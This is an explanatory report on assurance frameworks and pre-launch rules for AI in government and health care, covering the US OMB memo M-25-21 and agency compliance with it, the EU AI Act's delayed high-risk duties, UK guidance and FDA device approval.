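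Six experts also heard a short presentation of the framework, and most thought it sound. But the researchers saw no data or performance figures from either system and spoke to nobody who needed housing. They also didn't compare the framework with an ordinary review, which might have found the same problems. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

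The best-known of the five frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. According to Mukundan and colleagues, it calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it. An accompanying playbook recommends that they document their assumptions, consult experts in the field and respond when people use the system outside the tested conditions. Kim and colleagues think such standards are still quite broad.

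| Framework | What it demands | Who judges | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | An argument for each stage of a model's development | Whoever signs off the whole system | Case studies in health care, cars and aerospace; evaluation continues |
| York's ethics argument | Benefits, risks and restrictions for every group | A mixed team with the people affected | One imaginary example |
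| Third-party framework | Interviews, documents and grades | Outside assessors | Two pilots and six expert interviews |
| Validity Case | Answers to seven questions about each claim, including who can suspend the system | A designated assessor, independent if the stakes are high | None yet |
| NIST framework | Validity and reliability, among other things | Usually the organisation itself | Auditors increasingly refer to it, but that doesn't show less harm |

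A hospital could sensibly combine an AMLAS argument with a Validity Case. It could ask the triage tool's provider for the AMLAS argument about the model, since only the provider knows how it trained the model, and write its own Validity Case about its patients and nurses. Mukundan and colleagues divide the work in much the same way.

### Why an average score misleads

Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging scores across fitness checks, because strong evidence on one question can hide a serious weakness on another. Suppose the hospital scored each check out of 100 and launched any tool that averaged at least 70. A tool with 98 for domain correctness, 92 for ethics review and 20 for failure mitigation would pass, even if a patient it wrongly left waiting had no way to get their case reviewed again.

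However, someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should sometimes prefer a more accurate tool without appeals to a less accurate one with them. Leaving staff review aside, suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. If its tool is 98% accurate and appeals correct 30% of the mistakes, 1,400 people are left with a wrong decision. If the tool is 99% accurate and nobody can appeal, 1,000 are.

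But the 99% is an estimate, and appeals are one way an agency learns that its estimate was wrong. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, and the agency should have realized from this that something was wrong with its rules. The 1,000 people also have a complaint despite the low error rate, because each of them has lost money and nobody will look at the evidence again. And an agency with a 99% accurate tool can nearly always set up an appeal route too.

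Kim and colleagues give a system the grade of its weakest stage rather than an average. If assessors don't get enough access to judge a stage, the whole system gets the lowest grade, so a supplier gains nothing by hiding its records. But almost every system may fail under this rule. If a good team has a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent topics, it has only a 13% chance of passing all of them. Poor paperwork would also lower the grade as much as a dangerous fault does.

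A better rule is for the hospital to list a few requirements that a high score elsewhere can't make up for, such as a legal basis, a second review for patients who ask for one, and a working off switch. The hospital doesn't launch a tool that fails any of these, and it can weigh everything else together.

### Reading a file that someone else prepared

Suppliers will write many of these cases, and an official can find the weak points without being a statistician. She can start by looking for numbers that have no denominator. "The tool identified 47 heart attacks that staff had missed" is impressive if staff had missed 50 and much less so if they had missed 400. The claim also leaves out how many false alarms the tool raised.

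A large test may have used people unlike those the institution serves. A walk-in department may learn less from a supplier's test on 120,000 visits to hospitals where most urgent patients arrive by ambulance than from a test on 4,000 of its own visits.

A plan may say that "a senior nurse will review doubtful cases" when nobody has been assigned to do it. The official should ask who the nurse is, who covers the night shift and how many cases an hour they can handle. The official should also phone the nurse, who may not have been told about the plan.

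If the file cites independent reviewers, she should find out who paid them. Payment by the supplier doesn't make a review worthless, since companies pay their own financial auditors. But she should ask who chose the reviewers, whether their fee or future work depended on the result, and whether they were free to publish an unfavorable one. Researchers have similar ties. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work of Kim and colleagues, who want outside firms to carry out assurance.

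"Six months without a serious incident" also sounds better than it is. With nothing else to go on, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another equally long run without failure at about 50%. One way to get this figure is to assume that every daily failure rate was equally likely beforehand. After *n* days without a failure, the chance of *n* more is then

(*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1),

which is just over a half for any long run. Good reasons to believe that the system has no faults would improve the odds a lot. Someone who was already 95% confident of this could expect a run about ten times as long, or five years. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can have such confidence in a machine-learning model, because its inner workings are too obscure.

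Finally, the official can pick three figures from the file and ask to see the records behind them. The official can also ask what the supplier tested that didn't work, because a supplier that has found no faults probably hasn't looked very hard.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Even honest people can write a misleading case. A team whose job is to argue that its tool is acceptable tends to look for evidence that it is, and to question bad results more closely than good ones. West Midlands Police had this problem when they recommended a ban on football fans and then collected evidence to support it.

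A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses to improve safety. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge this danger and note that a 2009 review highlighted it after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They think safety cases help only if people use them to think about safety rather than treating them as just a document. They may be right, but an institution can't easily check whether its staff use them that way.

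It can check whether anyone has seriously attacked the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no remaining doubt would overturn it, and want people to argue against it as well as for it. The hospital could give an emergency doctor and an analyst from another department a week to find defeaters in the triage case. One of them might well ask how many of the 400 urgent patients needed an interpreter. The team should record every objection, who answered it and with what evidence. The critics should not report to the manager who wants the tool.

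This helps, but listing defeaters can become paperwork too. A team under pressure can list ten weak objections and quickly close them all. The hospital should therefore check how these objections have changed its decisions. If it has approved 20 tools without refusing any, limiting how one is used or attaching a condition, its critics are probably too weak or too polite.

### Do these frameworks reduce harm?

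There is very little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Aviation and nuclear power have long experience with safety cases, but they also have strict regulators and investigate their accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contribute. Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

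Part of the reason is that a proper test would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of newly launched tools cause serious harm within a year, and a good assurance case would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 435 tools launched with a case and 435 without. No hospital launches that many, and few would agree to choose at random which tools get a proper review.

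Researchers could easily run a smaller experiment. They could take one realistic file, hide ten faults in it, such as a missing denominator or a safeguard with no owner, and give it to 60 reviewers. Half would use a framework and half would review the file in their usual way. Comparing how many faults each group found, and how many reviewers in each group would have launched the tool anyway, would show whether the framework improves decisions. Finding out whether better decisions on paper reduce harm to patients would still require the larger study.

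## What the rules require before launch, and how far they are followed

The five assurance frameworks are voluntary, but a policy known as M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to check their riskiest AI before launch. Agencies must also publish some of the results, so outsiders can see roughly how far they comply. The European Union has put similar duties into law but has postponed the main ones until at least December 2027.

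### Which federal uses need checks

In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memo is meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but it also sets minimum checks for what it calls high-impact AI.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to things like housing, jobs and government services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets benefits and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can decide that a use on the list isn't high-impact, but an official must give the agency's chief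 AI officer written reasons. Having a person review the output doesn't automatically exempt the use.

OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's fraud questionnaire both worked that way, so a federal agency could launch a similar system without any of these checks, though other laws would still apply. M-25-21 also doesn't cover national security systems, and it gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't sue an agency simply for skipping a required test.

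### Testing and the impact assessment

Before launch, an agency must test a high-impact system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. Many agencies buy AI as a service and can't see the model, the code or the training data, but OMB still requires them to test it. The agency can send questions to the service and look at the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

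An agency does better to send test questions to the tool itself, if it can manage it, than to give them to the vendor. Suppose the invented benefits office wants to test a vendor's tool on 1,000 claims. Running them through the connection its staff will use shows what the staff will get, whereas a vendor given the claims could run them on a newer version or fix odd answers by hand. If the vendor has to run the test, the office should at least keep the correct answers to itself, do the scoring, and use different claims next time.

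OMB sets no numerical pass mark. It requires agencies to have a plan for withdrawing high-impact AI that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. One number could hardly suit both cancer scans and translation, but without one, the overpayment tool whose flags were wrong 73% of the time could pass if the office tested it and somebody accepted the risk.

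The agency must also complete an impact assessment before launch. It has seven parts, which the benefits office might fill in like this.

| Part | Possible entry for the overpayment tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit, compared with the present process | Finds 180 overpayments in 10,000 claims; officers' random checks find about 96 a year |
| Quality of the data and the model | The payroll file leaves out some small employers |
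| Effects on privacy and civil rights, with safeguards | Flags 490 people who owe nothing; no payment stops before the claimant answers |
| When to reassess | Every year, and after any major change to the model |
| Costs and savings | £50,000 a year in fees and staff time; £72,000 recovered |
| Independent review | "Nobody has tested this on claimants who need an interpreter" |
| Acceptance of the risk | Signed by the head of claims |

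Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this assessment produces no score. Its main weakness is the independent review. The reviewer works for the agency, and the only requirement is that they did not help develop the system. The head of claims must see the reviewer's comment about interpreters but can sign anyway.

### The other minimum practices

OMB requires five more practices, most of them with a qualification.

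| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Test the system and review its use periodically, looking for harm and for changes in the data or setting | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who use the system | None |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe that limits serious harm | The fail-safe only "when practicable" |
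| Appeals | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they write | "Where appropriate" |

Some of the qualifications make sense. A robot's emergency brake has to engage before anyone could approve braking, and nobody needs to appeal against a weather forecast. But the agency decides when an appeal is appropriate, and it may also have to pay for the appeals.

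Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for every high-impact use. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply.

One of the two exemptions is for pilots. A pilot doesn't have to meet the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency should still apply the practices where it can, and people should be able to opt out where possible. It would be hard to argue that Medicare's WISeR is limited enough to qualify.

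The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year.

### How much AI the agencies report

OMB combines agencies' published lists of their AI uses into a federal inventory. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), and the other figures are calculated from these two sources.

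| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| All uses except NASA's | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Uses that need extra checks | 351 | 445 | 27% |

Government Executive puts the growth at 105% because it compares 2025 with the 1,757 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). That was the December count, which OMB raised a month later when more agencies had reported.

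NASA has its own row because its total jumped from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research projects and hadn't greatly changed how it uses AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The last row is also only a rough comparison, since the previous administration defined its riskier uses a little differently.

The inventory includes systems that aren't yet in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial analysis of OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses and 1,479 in the stage before launch. The inventory omits all Defense Department and intelligence uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also doesn't require agencies to list every use of ordinary commercial products individually. If a federal official looked up a fact with Copilot, as someone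 at West Midlands Police did, that use might therefore have no entry of its own.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares some of the answers with the agencies' inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
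|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had paused or ended every use that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries on safeguards for all 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to before launch |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring plans unfinished, and no completed independent review |
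| State | It had not shut anything down | Two high-impact uses with no information about appeals, and a third retired |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No risk levels for any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still checking its uses | One deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet all the requirements |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not reply and had not posted updates. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. FedScoop doesn't give a result for each of the 28 agencies, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from its inquiry. Some of the gaps may have closed since then. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, was revised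 again on 4 May.

Two agencies reduced the number of uses they had to check by relabelling some as not high-impact. The Energy Department relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA relabelled a system for managing records. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agencies made them around the deadline, and the minimum practices would have stopped applying even if the new labels were wrong.

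Agencies could also have used waivers to avoid the requirements, but few did. FedScoop found one waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had already classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

Agencies had some excuses. The government had shut down for 43 days the previous autumn, and Homeland Security was in another partial shutdown. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. But agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, when the previous administration introduced them, so they had two years to prepare rather than one.

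### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, some of which can lead to a person being detained. They include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by their faces. Officers had been using it since May 2025, according to FedScoop.

The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. It had also retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The department reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact, so labels do sometimes become stricter.

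Other changes are harder to defend. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using a tool to read licence plates since September 2025. The tool is listed as a pilot in the new inventory, which could exempt it from the minimum practices, and the entries about its safeguards are gone. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE also revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although it was listed as not yet launched in the January inventory.

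In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. For example, a driver wrongly flagged by the licence plate tool can't find out from the inventory whether anyone tested the tool.

### When is AI "a principal basis"?

Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. They often argued that the AI's output wasn't a principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, because AI often informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

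The wording matters at the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported 447 uses, the most of any agency, but listed only two as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a planned tool that would give nursing scholarship essays a first score. The department marked the tool for extra checks in 2024 but not in 2025. A student whose essay gets a low first score might reasonably think the AI strongly influenced the result.

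The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services. The agency has accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact uses better.

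Agencies also do not seem to have relabelled everything they could. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the matched uses that needed extra checks in 2024, 175 (about 85%) still did in 2025, while agencies had downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department uses for law enforcement, so the downgrades may have significant consequences despite their small number.

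The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, tried to clarify the test in August 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that AI which summarises applications or screens résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of its stated procedures. OPM's chief information officer said some agencies had been too cautious, assuming that any AI in hiring needed the full set of checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly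 affect who gets a job.

OPM's test is sensible because it depends on what people do, not on their job titles, but it is hard to find out what they do. If officials accept 970 of 1,000 AI recommendations, they may have read all 1,000 applications and found 30 mistakes, or they may have read very few. If the agency planted 50 errors in the recommendations and the officials accepted 45 of them, the AI would clearly be the basis for the decisions. But once an agency exempts a tool because people review its output, M-25-21 no longer requires it to assess those people. OPM partly addresses this for résumé screening by asking agencies to check samples of the output for accuracy, but there is no such guidance for other uses.

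Staff shortages make independent review less likely. Will reports that the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" also wants more AI regulation and "kind of" disagrees with giving AI companies free rein.

### A new clause in contracts

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, issued a standard contract clause for AI in the autumn of 2026. Agencies could use it at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause protects government data and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The clause also lets the government evaluate language models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase critics find dangerously vague.

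The clause may help an agency that can't see inside a model, because contractors have to hand over some documentation and testing methods on request. But a contractor can make reasonable efforts and still supply a model that gets a quarter of disability claims wrong. An agency that needs a particular level of accuracy should state that level in its own contract, along with the cases it will use to measure accuracy.

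### What a completed form is worth

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics counted the entries for all 445 high-impact uses, including those not yet launched. Agencies reported that testing was finished for 45 and in progress for 82, and they reported nothing about testing for the other 318. They reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445.

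The blank entries show that many agencies couldn't or wouldn't document their checks in public on time, and people outside the government have no other easy way to find out whether the checks were done. A blank entry doesn't prove that an agency skipped them. The agency may have tested the system thoroughly without filling in the form, and some agencies have published fuller entries since. A system that hasn't launched may also not need its checks yet.

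A completed entry doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Like the hospital surveys, it doesn't show how thorough the testing was or whether the system passed. Agencies fill in the forms themselves, and the NASA entries show that an agency can describe its safeguards as adequate while its own inventory lists unfinished work. The inventory also doesn't record how many people a system harmed, so nobody can use it to compare harm between agencies that comply and agencies that don't.

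An inspector general could learn much more from a small audit. Veterans Affairs has 90 deployed high-impact uses with completed entries. Suppose ten of them were never really tested. An auditor who picked 30 of the 90 at random and asked for the test results would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor could also check whether the tests used the department's own patients and whether anyone had set a pass mark before testing.

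### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, for example by automatically assessing their finances or behaviour. A machine-learning tool that scores benefit claimants would therefore be harder to exempt from the EU's rules than from OMB's. But like M-25-21, the Act mostly leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people.

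Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The provider must also take account of automation bias and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

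The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system's performance, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. Public bodies and some companies, such as those that use AI to assess people's credit, must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes who the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the result to a national authority but doesn't need its permission to go ahead.

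The Act doesn't expressly require deployers, such as hospitals or benefits offices, to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before launch. M-25-21 is more demanding here because it makes the agency that uses a system responsible for testing it. The EU's advantage is that its rules are law, carry fines for companies that break them, and apply far beyond central government.

Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance with the Act, prepare the technical documents and sign a declaration, without an outside examiner. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, particularly if the provider hasn't followed official technical standards. For AI in products, the provider follows the product's existing procedure, which for medical devices often includes an outside body. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and authorities can still inspect a system later.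 But a company that has misunderstood benefits law will probably make the same mistake when it checks its own work.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply yet because the technical standards detailing their duties were late. Many countries had also been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce those duties. The Commission's argument is fair for the provider's duties, because without a standard, one company might decide that 80% is an "appropriate" accuracy for a hiring tool while another aims for 95%, and both might have to start again when the standard appears.

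Digital rights groups objected that the delay leaves people without protection while institutions keep adopting AI. The invented benefits office, which wrongly flags 490 people a year, would wrongly flag about 650 during the 16-month delay. Companies that prepared for the original date also gain nothing from it, and after one postponement others may put off preparing in the hope of a second.

The case for delaying deployers' duties is much weaker. A city doesn't need a European technical standard to write down whom its welfare tool will affect, who can switch it off and how people can complain. The EU could have postponed the provider's technical duties and kept the original date for the impact assessment. A city can also do an assessment voluntarily, as Amsterdam did when it examined Smart Check's effect on human rights before any of these duties applied.

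### The UK's reliance on guidance

The UK relies mainly on guidance and on existing law, such as data protection and equality law. Under government policy, central departments are supposed to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, but no act of Parliament requires this. The policy covers simple tools as well as machine learning, so it would include a system like Robodebt, which the US rules could miss.

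Guidance is also easier to update than a law, which helps when a model may be out of date within a year. But a department under pressure can treat guidance as optional. HMRC, for example, moved the payroll check in its child benefit scheme without formally assessing the risk.

### Approval of medical devices

Medicine has much stricter rules before launch, because a regulator can keep a product off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence that a device is safe and effective for the use its maker describes. For most AI devices, the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

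This tests the product more than its use in a particular hospital. A specialist cancer clinic and a screening programme can buy the same approved tool, but a larger share of its positive results will be wrong in the screening programme, because far fewer of the people it tests have cancer. The approval also can't show whether their scanners produce similar images, whether their doctors follow the tool too readily, or who will see the healthy people the screening programme calls back.

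OMB's policy adds some of the missing checks for federal hospitals because it presumes that the medical functions of such devices are high-impact. A Veterans Affairs hospital that buys an approved tool for reading breast scans must therefore still test it, train the staff who will use it and monitor the results.
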